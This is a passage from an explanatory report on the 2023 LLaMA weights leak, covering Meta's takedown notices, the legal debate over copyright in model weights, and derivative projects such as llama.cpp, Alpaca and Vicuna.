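Almost all of the draft argues that LLaMA could not have copyright protection. It does not mention that the repository contained no weights. That objection was probably simpler, and it fits the grounds for a counter-notice well. The Copyright Office gives the example of material that "does not include the work the rightsholder claims to have been infringed". The omission probably came from the prompt, which described llama-dl as a repository "distributing LLaMA" and did not explain that it contained a script and that the weights were elsewhere.

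Fairly good evidence suggests that someone filed a counter-notice. Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*, summarising a Business Insider report in early 2024, said the affected user had filed one arguing that the content did not qualify for copyright protection. GitHub then restored the content, and Meta apparently took no further legal action. This account is second-hand and loosely describes the material as "specifications" and code, but the argument matches Presser's draft. The repository also came back online. SourcePulse, a directory of software projects, listed Presser's llama-dl as a live GitHub repository in early 2026, with 4,143 stars (bookmarks from other users). Presser probably filed some version of the draft, though the wording may have differed.

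Plagiarism Today does not give a date for the restoration. If GitHub received the counter-notice on Friday 31 March, the tenth business day was 14 April and the fourteenth was 20 April, so llama-dl would have been offline for between three and a half and just over four weeks. GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice* gives the waiting period as "10-14 days" without specifying business days, but section 512 counts business days, so restoring the repository after only ten calendar days would have been too early.

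To keep llama-dl offline after a counter-notice, Meta would have had to sue Presser, an individual researcher. For a US work, it would first have had to register a copyright, then defend that copyright in court. Meta could easily have lost because the repository contained no weights, without getting a ruling on whether the copyright was valid. The only consequence of doing nothing was the return of a script many people already had.

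Under its procedure, GitHub restores content if the claimant does not sue in time, whatever the merits, so it did not decide that Presser was right. GitHub restored Multi Theft Auto, a long-running modification for the Grand Theft Auto games, in the same way after a notice allegedly sent by the games' owner, Take-Two Interactive, over a claim that the project shared leaked source code. Its developers denied using any infringing code, and Take-Two did not sue, according to TorrentFreak's *GitHub Restores Repo of GTA Mod ‘Multi Theft Auto’*.

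The 402 forks may not have come back when llama-dl did. Presser's draft counter-notice asked GitHub to reinstate only his own repository, and the forks belonged to other people. Some of them may have sent their own counter-notices, but most probably had little reason to give Meta their home addresses for a copied script.

### The mirror on Cloudflare

Cloudflare stored the files that llama-dl downloaded. The script had to contain the mirror's address to work, so OpSec could have found it by opening the file. A notice to Cloudflare would have been an ordinary hosting complaint under subsection (c), much like the one to Hugging Face. If it had succeeded, it would have disabled the original script and every working fork at once.

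There is no public evidence that Meta sent Cloudflare a takedown notice. OpSec's letter to GitHub listed only the llama-dl repository. Presser described the mirror in detail to The Verge on 6 March and did not mention a complaint, but that was two weeks before the letter. Meta may have contacted Cloudflare privately later. Although llama-dl is online again, this does not show whether Meta sent Cloudflare a notice, because GitHub can display a script even if the address in it no longer works.

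The table lists the four main routes to the weights, with the part of section 512 that applies to each.

| Route | What the service held | Part of section 512 | Meta's known action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face repositories | The weights | (c), storage | Takedown request, about 6 March 2023 |
| llama-dl on GitHub | A script and a README page | (c), storage, or (d), links | Takedown notice, 20 March 2023 |
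| Presser's mirror on Cloudflare R2 | The weights | (c), storage | None known |
| The torrent | Nothing, since internet providers only carried the data | (a), transmission | None known |

Section 512(a) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act protects companies that only carry data between other people's computers, and it does not require them to respond to takedown notices. The people sharing the torrent had the weights on their own machines, so Meta had no hosting company to send a notice to. Meta could only have pursued those people individually or asked websites to remove the magnet link.

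## Whether Meta had a right it could enforce

Meta's takedown notices depended on a copyright in LLaMA's weights, and Meta probably had no such copyright in the United States. No US court is known to have decided the question. Meta had other possible claims, but mainly against the approved applicant whose copy leaked and the people who used that applicant's download link. It had very little basis for a claim against someone who had only joined the torrent.

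### The case against copyright in weights

Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, argue in detail that copyright is unlikely to cover model weights in most cases (*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Indiana Law Journal, 2025).

Henderson and Lemley's first reason is that US copyright requires a human author. On 16 March 2023, four days before Meta's letter to GitHub, the US Copyright Office published guidance on material made with AI. To register such a work, a person must have had "creative control" over it and "actually formed" the elements that make it original. The Office compared typing a prompt to giving instructions to a commissioned artist, which does not make the customer the author of the painting. Henderson and Lemley think training a model is similar. Engineers at Meta chose the text and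 the training method, but a program set the value of each of LLaMA's 65 billion weights.

The courts have since upheld the human-authorship rule. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register a work created by his AI model. When the Copyright Office refused, he went to court, according to the legal newspaper Daily Journal. He lost at two levels, and by March 2026 the Supreme Court had declined to hear a challenge, according to *Artificial intelligence and copyright* on Kris Yotam's wiki. But Thaler's case was an easy one, because he presented the machine as the sole creator. Meta would presumably argue that its engineers were the authors and that the training program was their tool.

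The second reason is that weights are functional. Section 102(b) of the Copyright Act denies protection to "any idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery". Henderson and Lemley regard weights as a procedure for turning inputs into outputs. An article in Lawfare about free speech similarly distinguishes source code, which programmers use to express ideas to each other, from weights, which serve only as instructions to a machine. In a letter to the Copyright Office about a later Llama model, Meta (2024) described parameters as "the numeric values that determine the behavior" of a language model. That sounds more like the settings of a machine than something a person wrote, though it isn't a legal concession.

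Lemley represented Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a lawsuit over LLaMA's training data, until January 2025, when he dropped the company as a client because of Mark Zuckerberg's conduct, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Lawyer Lemley Quits AI Case Citing Zuckerberg ‘Descent’* (2025). He still believed Meta was right about copyright in that case and hoped it would win, SFGate's *Prominent Bay Area lawyer skewers Mark Zuckerberg, fires Meta as a client* (2025) reported. The biographical note in his article with Henderson gives his university post and law firm but does not mention Meta. The omission matters less than it might elsewhere because his conclusion about weights undermines Meta's takedown notices.

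### The case for copyright in weights

Meta's best precedent is *Apple v. Franklin* (1983), in which a federal appeals court held that copyright protects object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, even though people can't read it. People who downloaded LLaMA also copied an unreadable file in full, rather than borrowing an idea or an interface from it.

Henderson and Lemley reply that object code still reflects a programmer's choices. The programmer writes instructions in a programming language, and a program called a compiler translates them into object code.

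A defender of copyright could answer that training is also a kind of compiling, with the training data as the source code. This analogy doesn't help Meta much, because millions of other people wrote nearly all of the text on which it trained LLaMA.

Henderson and Lemley's comparison with prompting probably understates the role of Meta's engineers, who made many more decisions than someone typing a prompt. Photography is a better comparison. The Supreme Court recognised photographers as authors in *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884), although a photographer doesn't set the colour of each point in a picture. But a photographer chooses the scene, pose and light, and viewers can see those choices in the photograph. LLaMA's engineers were trying to lower the model's prediction error. They could not foresee the resulting weights and had no reason to prefer one set over another that worked equally well.

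Meta could also point to its selection of training data. Copyright can protect a compilation, such as an anthology, if someone selected or arranged the contents creatively, even if other people own the individual pieces. Touvron and colleagues made such choices. They took 82% of LLaMA's training text from two collections of crawled web pages, which they filtered for quality, and the rest from sources such as books, Wikipedia and scientific papers.

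This argument has several problems. In *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), the Supreme Court refused to protect the listings in a telephone directory because compiling them had taken effort but no creativity. By the same reasoning, the million processor-hours that Meta spent on the largest model do not count towards authorship. Henderson and Lemley doubt that automated crawling and filtering are creative enough to qualify either.

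Even if Meta had a copyright in its selection of texts, that copyright would cover the weights only if they reproduced the selection. Someone with the LLaMA files cannot read off a list of the documents Meta used, and individual documents can affect the model a great deal or hardly at all. An anthology's selection, by contrast, is visible in its table of contents.

Henderson and Lemley also consider a theory in which a developer writes its own text, trains the model until it memorises that text, and then claims that anyone who copies the weights is copying the text. They doubt that any developer would try this in court, because it would have to argue that models store copies of their training data, which is what authors suing AI companies allege.

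Meta had a good claim to copyright in LLaMA's program code, but it had released that code under an open-source licence, and other software could run the weights anyway.

### The four arguments in the counter-notice

Presser's draft counter-notice gave four reasons why LLaMA could not have copyright protection. Only the last, about function, is strong. The draft left out what was probably the best argument available, that LLaMA had no human author.

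The draft began by mistakenly claiming that most of LLaMA's training data was in the public domain. Text that anyone can read on the web can still have an owner, and most recent writing there does. For example, Kadrey, Silverman and Golden (2023) pointed out in their *Complaint* against Meta that one of LLaMA's two book sources was Books3, a collection of 196,640 books copied from a pirate library called Bibliotik. The three plaintiffs, all published authors, found many of their own books in it.

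The conclusion would not follow even if the claim were true. The *Odyssey* is in the public domain, but a modern translator can own the copyright in their translation.

The second argument was that neural networks learn facts and ideas, which copyright doesn't protect. But a chemistry textbook also contains facts and ideas, and copyright still prevents people from photocopying it. The argument would help someone who trained a new model using the methods in Meta's paper, but LLaMA's downloaders had copied the weights themselves. It would be stronger if the weights were facts, like measurements of how often one word follows another, but they are only partly like that because they also depend on the random values training started from.

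The draft then invoked merger, a rule that denies protection when an idea can be expressed in only one or a few ways, because owning the expression would then mean owning the idea. *Are AI models' weights protected databases?*, a post on Wolters Kluwer's legal blog, makes a more careful version of this argument under European law. It argues that each weight is a simple instruction that can be expressed only as a number.

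The merger argument, that an idea can be expressed in only one or a few ways, works for a single weight but not for the whole file. If engineers trained LLaMA again from different random values, they would get different numbers and a model of about the same quality. They could even rearrange the units within a layer, along with their connections, and get a different file that gives the same answers. There are many ways to express "a language model this good", so the merger argument fails. The file still lacks an author, however, because nobody chose Meta's version for its expression.

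The draft's argument about function is mostly sound because it relies on section 102(b). It needs some support, though, because copyright protects computer programs even though every program has a function. Courts deal with this by separating a program's functional elements from the programmer's expression. With weights, it is hard to identify any expression that would remain.

### Rulings since the leak and the law abroad

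The closest ruling so far came from China. On 31 March 2025, the Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled for Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, against the company Yiruike over an AI model that transforms photographs. According to National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025), the court protected the model under China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law but not under its copyright law. It held that a model's structure and parameters "constitute competitive interests", as China Law & Practice's *In the News* (2025) translates it.

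Yiruike had used Douyin's structure and parameters directly to offer similar photo effects in its own app. According to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq, the court reasoned that Douyin had gained a competitive advantage through extensive training and that Yiruike's version substituted for Douyin's. China's highest court later included a case about model weights in a list meant to make lower courts' decisions more consistent, according to China IP Law Update's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025*.

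The Beijing approach protects a developer's investment without the need to identify an author. It suits disputes between competing companies, but it is less clear that it would cover a hobbyist who gives weights away. In the United States, Meta's 2026 legal notice to the Heretic project might have led to a test of Meta's rights, but the project took down its modified Llama models.

The Wolters Kluwer post makes a serious case for protecting weights in Europe. Its author doubts that copyright applies, for much the same reasons as Henderson and Lemley, but thinks weights could qualify for the EU's separate database right. This right lasts 15 years and lets the maker of a database stop others from extracting or reusing a substantial part of it. It protects substantial investment and does not require creativity.

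The first question is whether a weights file is a database, meaning a collection of independent items that are systematically arranged and individually accessible. A single weight means nothing to a human reader, but in 2015 the EU's Court of Justice accepted that a topographical map can be a database, and it considered the extracted information's value to anyone interested in it. The author thinks this reasoning is broad enough to cover weights.

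The investment requirement is harder to meet. The Court of Justice counts money spent on finding and collecting existing material, but not money spent on creating it. Training seems to create the weights, so its cost would not count. The author replies that training organises information already in the data, or that the weights, being numbers, existed beforehand. The first reply is at least arguable. The second goes too far, because it implies that nobody has ever created a number, and the court's distinction would then never apply to numerical data.

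Meta probably couldn't have used this right anyway, since only people and companies based in the EU can hold it. Meta Platforms is a Delaware corporation with its headquarters in California.

British law was more favourable to developers in one respect. At the time of the leak, the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 treated whoever made the necessary arrangements for a computer-generated work as its author. Meta could have used this rule to get around the lack of a human author, but it would still have had to show that a file of numbers was an original literary work.

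Recent European rulings on weights mostly address a different question, which is whether a model contains copies of other people's works. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the High Court in London held that an image generator's weights were not "infringing copies", because they had never stored Getty's pictures, according to A&O Shearman's *AI models trained abroad do not infringe when deployed in the UK*. *Copyright Lawsuits v. AI Companies* (2026), a survey of AI litigation by ChatGPT Is Eating the World, lists the case as on appeal in February 2026.

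A Munich court took the opposite view in a case about song lyrics that OpenAI's models had memorised. The Decoder reports that the court treated fixing a work in a model's parameters as reproducing the work. On that reasoning, a songwriter could have a stronger copyright claim over a weights file than the company that trained the model.

### Contract and trade secrets

Meta's most straightforward claim was against the applicant whose copy leaked. If the applicant had accepted the LLaMA licence and passed on the weights without permission, Meta could sue for breach of contract. It would have to prove who was responsible, and it would struggle to show how much money it had lost, since it had been giving the model away.

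Section 301 of the Copyright Act could also block a contract claim, because it overrides state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright, and state law governs contracts. This rule, called preemption, can apply even when copyright doesn't protect the material. Otherwise, a company could use its terms of service to create a private copyright in things that Congress left free for anyone to use.

US courts disagree about how far preemption extends to contracts. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), an appeals court in Chicago enforced a licence that banned commercial use of a database. In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), an appeals court in New York refused to let a lyrics website enforce its terms against Google, because the site was trying to control copying of lyrics it didn't own. A federal judge in California reached a similar result in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a case about copying posts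 from a social network.

Henderson and Lemley think that terms against harmful uses are more likely to survive than terms that restrict copying or competition. LLaMA's ban on military use might therefore have a better chance in court than its ban on sharing the files, which was the one Meta needed to enforce.

A contract also binds only the people who agree to it. People who downloaded LLaMA through the torrent or from Hugging Face had made no agreement with Meta, so a better contract would not have given Meta a claim against them. The Leaflet's *The Heart of AI is Not the Code; It is the Weights* describes careful contract drafting as the last real line of defence for weights, which may be good advice for a company dealing with known customers.

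Trade secret law protects information that is valuable because it isn't generally known, provided that the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Even someone with no connection to the owner can be liable for acquiring a secret while knowing that another person obtained or disclosed it improperly. Some of the people who downloaded LLaMA in the first hours after the 4chan post might have fit this description.

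Meta would have had to show that it had kept the weights secret. It had given them to an unknown number of outside researchers, under a licence that allowed the researchers to "distribute" copies without making clear to whom. Approving applications one at a time was some evidence of secrecy, but a strict confidentiality agreement would have been much stronger evidence.

Publication then destroyed whatever secret there was. A California appeals court decided a similar case, *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), about a leaked method for decrypting DVDs. It refused to uphold an order against a man who had posted a decryption program online, because the information had probably spread too widely to still be a secret. Meta could have argued in the first day or two that LLaMA had not yet spread that far, but the weights had been publicly available for 18 days by the time it wrote to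 GitHub.

### Using someone else's download link

Meta had a different kind of claim against Presser and the people who ran his script while the download link still worked, because they had fetched files from Meta's own server with a link meant for someone else. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal anti-hacking law, prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation and lets some victims sue.

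The Supreme Court narrowed the CFAA in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), holding that people do not break the law merely by misusing information they are allowed to access. This would protect an approved researcher who downloaded LLaMA properly and then shared it. The people who used someone else's link are in a weaker position because Meta never approved them. Henderson and Lemley write that sharing passwords to avoid paying for a site might violate the Act, and a link containing its own authorisation works rather like a password.

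The users' best answer is that the server required only the link, which was circulating publicly. Courts have been reluctant to treat visits to public web pages as hacking. But Meta had not published these files on an open page, and Presser realised that the link was private and had been issued to somebody else. Meta's argument is therefore quite plausible. Meta would also have had to show a qualifying loss, generally at least $5,000 within a year, perhaps from the cost of investigating the downloads.

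Such a claim would have covered only the short period before Meta disabled the link. People who used the Cloudflare mirror or the torrent did not need access to Meta's computers.

Another part of the DMCA, section 1201, prohibits bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. Meta could have argued that the personal link was such a lock, but it would again have needed a copyright in the weights. A claim of trespass to chattels, which covers interference with someone's property, would not have required a copyright. In California, however, Meta would have had to show damage to its servers, and there is no sign that the downloads caused any.

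### Liability for a false takedown notice

Section 512(f) of the DMCA makes senders of takedown notices liable for knowing misrepresentations, but not for honest mistakes. Even if Meta had no copyright in the weights, the people whose uploads it removed would have no claim under that section if Meta honestly believed the uploads were infringing. Federal courts in California accept such a belief even if it was unreasonable.

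The section has worked before in a dispute over leaked files. In 2003, students published internal emails from Diebold, a maker of voting machines, and Diebold sent takedown notices to internet providers. One target was a news site that only linked to the emails. Much of the archive discussed technical problems with the machines, and in *Online Policy Group v. Diebold* (2004), a federal court in California thought publishing those emails was plainly fair use. The court found that Diebold had knowingly misrepresented its rights, and the company paid $125,000.

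A case against Meta over the Hugging Face notice would be much weaker. The law on model weights was unsettled, so Meta's lawyers could honestly have believed that copyright protected a file their company had spent so much to make.

The GitHub notice is easier to criticise because llama-dl contained no weights. Presser could have argued that OpSec knew it was describing a script as infringing material, and Meta would have answered that the script helped people infringe. Presser would also have had to prove that the removal caused him a loss. His repository was free and later came back online, so a lawsuit would have been expensive relative to what he could hope to recover. There is no public sign that he filed one.

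### The charge of inconsistency

Critics objected that Meta had used other people's copyrighted works without permission and then used copyright to protect the resulting model. Plagiarism Today attributes this criticism to Franklin Graves, who writes for the legal website IPWatchdog, and others. The criticism gained force after July 2023, when the authors Richard Kadrey, Sarah Silverman and Christopher Golden sued Meta in a federal court in California. Meta defended its use of their books as lawful.

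In their lawsuit, Kadrey and colleagues wrote that Meta had claimed copyright over LLaMA in a takedown notice to a programmer "who had released a tool that helped users download" the leaked models. The description of the tool fits llama-dl, but Meta's contractor had addressed the notice to GitHub rather than to the programmer.

They also argued that Meta's claim to be LLaMA's sole copyright owner was false. In their view, LLaMA could not work without the expression extracted from their books. They said this made it an infringing "derivative work", like an unauthorised translation, so Meta could not own it. They sued under section 1202 of the DMCA, which prohibits false copyright information.

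Judge Vince Chhabria rejected this theory in his *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2023). He called it "nonsensical" because the models could not be understood as a recasting or adaptation of any of the plaintiffs' books. The claim about false copyright information therefore failed as well. He did not decide whether Meta owned a copyright in LLaMA, because he did not have to.

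In June 2025, Chhabria ruled that Meta's use of works by 13 authors to train its models was fair use. Sookman (2025), a lawyer's account of the decision, quotes him calling the use "highly transformative", which meant the authors had to win decisively on harm to the market for their books. The ruling was limited to the case they had presented. In a later order, *Order Granting Meta's Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California), he wrote that the copying was fair use "based on the evidence presented at summary judgment".

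Some of the authors' other copyright claims went ahead, according to Hogan Lovells' *Kadrey et. Al. v. Meta Platforms Inc*. One was that Meta had distributed pirated books to other people while downloading them over BitTorrent, the same technology that spread LLaMA. The argument over training data has continued in other cases, including one that the academic publisher Cognella filed against Meta in May 2026. Cognella's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that Meta exploited the publisher's works to build the Llama models.

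Meta's two positions do not strictly contradict each other. A historian who reads hundreds of copyrighted books and quotes from some of them under fair use still owns the copyright in the resulting history and can object to pirated copies. Meta could likewise argue that training made something new out of the books, whereas the people who shared LLaMA copied the whole file unchanged. Henderson and Lemley draw a similar contrast between "flat-out copying of a model" and training a new model on an earlier one's output or weights, which seems to them the kind of transformative use that AI companies favour when they train on other people's material.

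The positions are harder to reconcile on what the weights contain. Meta's defence in the training cases is easier if a model holds statistical patterns rather than anyone's writing, but it is then difficult to say what in the weights Meta's engineers wrote. If Meta instead claimed the weights as a compilation of its training data, it would help the authors who say the weights contain their books.

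Meta's copyright would also have depended partly on winning the training cases. Under section 103(a) of the Copyright Act, copyright does not protect any part of a work that unlawfully uses someone else's copyrighted material. When Meta sent its notices in March 2023, no court had ruled on whether training LLaMA was lawful.

The LLaMA licence is harder to defend as consistent. Meta trained LLaMA on books without their authors' permission, but it restricted what researchers could do with the model's output, including using it to train another model. Henderson and Lemley call this sort of arrangement an "uncomfortable asymmetry", in which developers use the world's data freely while controlling their own models' output.

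Meta's success in *Kadrey* could also make it harder for Meta to rely on state law. Chhabria dismissed the authors' claims for unjust enrichment and negligence in 2023 because copyright law preempted them. In March 2025 he dismissed a claim under California's computer-access law for the same reason, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025). If Meta sued someone under state law for copying LLaMA, the defendant could cite those rulings. Meta could more easily distinguish a claim about access to its own server from the dismissed claims, because it would concern the use of Meta's computers as well as the copying of a file.

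## What people built from the leaked weights

Ten days after the leak, hobbyists were sharing at least five different torrents of LLaMA, and two of its four models ran on a laptop. By the end of March 2023, university teams had trained LLaMA further to make chatbots, and in April another group set out to rebuild it from scratch. Most of these versions differed from the files Meta had released, which made it harder for Meta to list what it wanted removed in a takedown notice.

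### Converted files

Meta's files had names like "consolidated.00.pth" and were in a format made for Meta's own code. Many hobbyists preferred other programs, such as text-generation-webui, which adds a chat window to a model running at home. These programs needed the weights in the format that Hugging Face's software uses.

The GitHub user cedrickchee saved a copy of one installation guide on 12 March as *Meta's LLaMA 4-bit chatbot guide for language model hackers and engineer* (cedrickchee, 2023). It told readers that the original leaked weights would not work, and it listed five torrents:

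- Meta's original files
- a first conversion to Hugging Face's layout, already obsolete
- a corrected conversion, which the hobbyist programs had required since 9 March
- a 4-bit version
- a newer 4-bit version, announced on 11 March

Each torrent had its own magnet link, so a notice that listed only the original link would have covered one of the five. People who had Meta's files could also run the conversion script themselves, producing copies that had never been online.

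Meta could still have found many copies by searching for "LLaMA", since uploaders usually put the name in the title so that people could find their files.

### llama.cpp

Georgi Gerganov, a programmer in Sofia, Bulgaria, released llama.cpp, a program for running LLaMA written in pure C/C++, on 10 March 2023. In his first README, he described it as "hacked in an evening". It supported only the 7B model. The quantised version, which used rounded weights, ran only on Macs with Apple's own processors, and Gerganov did not yet know how much the rounding harmed the output. His sample run generated about 16 tokens a second.

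He was not the first to run LLaMA at 4 bits. The guide that cedrickchee saved included instructions, dated 9 March, for doing so on graphics cards with as little as 6 GB of memory, but the setup was fiddly and required a suitable card. llama.cpp ran on the computer's main processor instead. A user converted Meta's files to llama.cpp's format with one command, quantised them with another, and could then type a prompt.

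The developer Simon Willison ran the 7B model on his laptop the night llama.cpp came out and the 13B model the next morning. He wrote in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment* (Willison, 2023) that he had expected to wait a few more years to run a GPT-3 class model on his own hardware. Over the next two days, other people ran the 7B model on a Raspberry Pi, a credit-card-sized computer, at 10 seconds per token, and on a Pixel 6 phone at 26 seconds per token. At those speeds, a 100-token paragraph takes about 17 minutes on the Raspberry Pi and 43 minutes on the phone, which is too slow for practical use.

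llama.cpp's file format soon changed as well. At the end of March, volunteers rearranged the files so that a computer could use the weights straight from disk without first making a second copy in memory. The 65B model went from eight files to one. Justine (2023), one of those volunteers, explained that many users had deleted Meta's original files to save space, so the project gave them a script to convert their old llama.cpp files directly. After that, none of the model files these users had were identical to anything Meta had issued.

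By mid-2023, the *llama.cpp* README described five quantised formats, ranging from 4.5 to 8.5 bits per weight. Counting the 16-bit version, each of the four LLaMA models could exist in six forms, so one program could turn Meta's release into 24 different sets of files without further training.

The project also published checksums, which are fingerprints of individual files, so that users could verify their copies before reporting a fault. Someone who had downloaded LLaMA from a stranger could use them to check that the files were genuine, and Meta or a host could have used them to look for copies.

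llama.cpp probably did more than Presser's download script to make the leaked weights useful, but it was a much poorer target for a takedown notice. It consisted of Gerganov's and other volunteers' code and contained no weights. The README banned magnet links and all other links to model downloads, even in discussions, and sent people to Meta to request access.

### Alpaca

LLaMA could continue a text but had not been trained to follow instructions. Someone who wanted a poem about pandas had to begin with "Here is a poem about pandas:" instead of asking for one, as Willison explained in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* (2023).

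On 13 March, a team at Stanford University announced that it had largely fixed this for less than $600. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, describe three steps:

1. They took 175 instructions with answers, which people had written by hand for an earlier research project.
2. They showed examples from this set to text-davinci-003, a model that OpenAI sold access to, and had it write more. This produced 52,000 instructions with answers and cost less than $500.
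3. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the 52,000 examples. This took three hours on eight Nvidia A100 processors and cost less than $100.

The third step used 24 processor-hours. Training LLaMA-7B had taken about 82,000, according to LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), the announcement of a later chatbot. The Stanford team added a valuable ability with about 1/3,400 of the computing time because Meta had already done the rest of the training. Tatsunori Hashimoto, one of the researchers, told The Stanford Daily (*How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT*, 2023) that much of Alpaca's performance came from LLaMA, and that the base model was "still a key bottleneck".

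In a blind comparison, Alpaca's five student authors preferred its answers 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times. This is limited evidence that the models were equally good, because the judges had built one of them and the test covered only single questions. LMSYS also later pointed out that good chatbots could all handle this set of questions, which made the chatbots hard to tell apart. Alpaca made things up more often than text-davinci-003, and gave Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania. Alpaca's lasting result is its low cost, since any current model would easily beat both.

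Taori and colleagues put a demonstration of Alpaca online and closed it on 21 March, citing the hosting costs and "the inadequacies of our content filters". They had screened the demo with OpenAI's moderation service and added a hidden statistical mark to the output so that others could detect Alpaca's text. They acknowledged that people could get around both measures once they had the weights or had trained their own model.

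They published the examples and the recipe immediately but held back the weights while they asked Meta for guidance. This barely delayed others. Willison (2023) noted that by 16 March, Replicate, a company that runs AI models for customers, had trained its own copy and published instructions. Following the instructions required LLaMA and a few hours on one or more rented A100s.

Later that month, the Stanford graduate Eric J. Wang released Alpaca-LoRA. It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of additional ones, which reduces the memory needed for training. By 2 April, more than 2,400 people had forked the Stanford team's own code, The Stanford Daily reported.

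People then combined these methods. GPT4All was another chatbot built on LLaMA, and its developers released a model they had both fine-tuned and quantised. To run it in mid-2023, a llama.cpp user had to add one small file from LLaMA and another from Alpaca, then convert the model from an obsolete format. The result could not have existed without LLaMA, but Meta would have had trouble describing it as a copy of LLaMA in a takedown notice.

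### Vicuna and weight differences

LMSYS released Vicuna on 30 March. The group's researchers came mostly from American universities, including the University of California, Berkeley. They fine-tuned LLaMA on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted on a sharing website. The table compares the costs the two teams reported.

| Model | Training material | Training cost |
|---|---|---|
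| LLaMA-7B | 1 trillion tokens | About 82,000 processor-hours |
| Alpaca-7B | 52,000 generated examples | Under $100, plus under $500 for the examples |
| Vicuna-7B | About 70,000 conversations | About $140 |
| Vicuna-13B | About 70,000 conversations | About $300 |

LMSYS asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, to grade answers to 80 questions. The 13B version of Vicuna scored 638 points, 92% of ChatGPT's 693. The group called this evaluation "fun and non-scientific" and found that GPT-4 was poor at grading mathematics and code.

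LMSYS did not at first publish Vicuna's weights in usable form. It published a weight difference, also called a delta, which is the new weights minus LLaMA's. With three invented weights, the subtraction looks like this:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 0.52 | −1.25 | 0.30 |
| LLaMA | 0.50 | −1.20 | 0.30 |
| Published difference | 0.02 | −0.05 | 0.00 |

A user who has LLaMA adds the differences to its weights: 0.50 + 0.02 gives 0.52, −1.20 − 0.05 gives −1.25, and 0.30 + 0 gives 0.30. Someone without LLaMA has only 0.02, −0.05 and 0.00, which do not work as a model. They also cannot work out the original weights, because any number of pairs differ by 0.02, such as 3.02 and 3.00.

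The difference between Vicuna's weights and LLaMA's has an entry for every weight, so it takes up as much space as the full model, about 26 GB for the 13B version at 16 bits. Adding it to LLaMA's weights took a single command but needed around 60 GB of memory, according to the documentation for *FastChat*, the software LMSYS released with Vicuna.

LMSYS explained that it published only the difference between its model's weights and LLaMA's "to comply with the LLaMA model license". The licence did not clearly require this. Meta let researchers distribute derivative works, and the attribution clause covered those works too, so a team could reasonably have read the licence as permission to publish a whole fine-tuned model. But researchers could not sublicense their rights, so people who downloaded the full weights would have had no licence from Meta to use them. Publishing only the difference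 was more careful, since each user still had to get LLaMA elsewhere.

Stanford did the same for Alpaca a month after announcing it. The model card, *Stanford Alpaca-7B*, explains how to rebuild the model from "Meta's released weights", and Featherless' *tatsu-lab/alpaca-7b-wdiff* (2023) dates the release to 13 April. It is unclear whether Meta had approved the release or the team had given up waiting for an answer.

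In principle, the method left Meta in control of who could use Vicuna, but anyone could get LLaMA from a torrent, and some developers said so fairly openly. *How to Prepare Vicuna Weight*, a set of instructions for an image-reading chatbot called MiniGPT-4, gave users a choice between following Hugging Face's guide to obtaining LLaMA and getting it from the internet. LMSYS complied with the licence as it understood it, but without the leak, much of its public audience could not have used the weight differences it released.

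The method also stopped working as soon as one person did the addition and uploaded the result. Another user's *Vicuna Model Card* on Hugging Face describes such a file as "delta v1.1 merge" and lists its licence as Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use. LMSYS had applied that licence to its code but described the model as non-commercial. People who found the merged file could easily have concluded that they were free to build a product on it.

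In June 2023, LMSYS stopped publishing Vicuna as a set of differences from LLaMA's weights and released complete weights for the next version, which it still built on the original LLaMA. The European Open Source AI Index notes that these weights "do not require applying delta". In August, LMSYS moved to Llama 2, which Meta had released on more permissive terms.

A merged Vicuna model is a usable model derived from LLaMA, but a takedown search that matched files against Meta's fingerprints would probably miss it. A difference file contains none of LLaMA's weights, so to have one taken down, Meta would have had to argue that numbers calculated from LLaMA infringed its copyright even though nobody could recover LLaMA from them.

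### What depended on the leak

Approved researchers would probably have done much of the academic work without the leak. Taori and colleagues do not explain how they got LLaMA, but they worked at a university, thanked Meta for releasing the models and asked the company how to publish their own weights. A team using a pirated copy would have had good reason to avoid Meta's attention.

Instruction training was an obvious next step. Douwe Kiela, an adjunct professor at Stanford who had worked at Facebook and Hugging Face, told The Stanford Daily that "the race was on" as soon as LLaMA came out and that somebody was going to be first. The members of LMSYS were university researchers and could have applied to Meta for access.

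Alfredo Ortega, a software engineer and 4chan user, turned LLaMA-13B into a chatbot nicknamed BasedGPT, which people prompted to produce hate speech. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, Ortega said the download had been legitimate. If so, Meta's application process would have allowed this project even without the leak.

The leak's main effect was to let more people take part. People who had never applied to Meta, or were still waiting for an answer, used the converted and 4-bit torrents. llama.cpp, a program for running LLaMA at home, had 19,000 stars on GitHub by 5 April, and Justine gave anonymous people from 4chan much of the credit for its faster loading. Justine also wrote that many of those excited about LLaMA had signed up with Meta, so not everyone around the project necessarily had a leaked copy. But llama.cpp would have attracted far fewer users and volunteers if only approved researchers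 had been able to try LLaMA.

### Rebuilding LLaMA from open data

Businesses still had a reason to avoid LLaMA, since its licence prohibited commercial use and a leaked copy came with no licence. In March, Willison predicted that unless Meta relaxed its terms, LLaMA would mostly serve to show that home computers could run such models. Other groups soon began working on a replacement.

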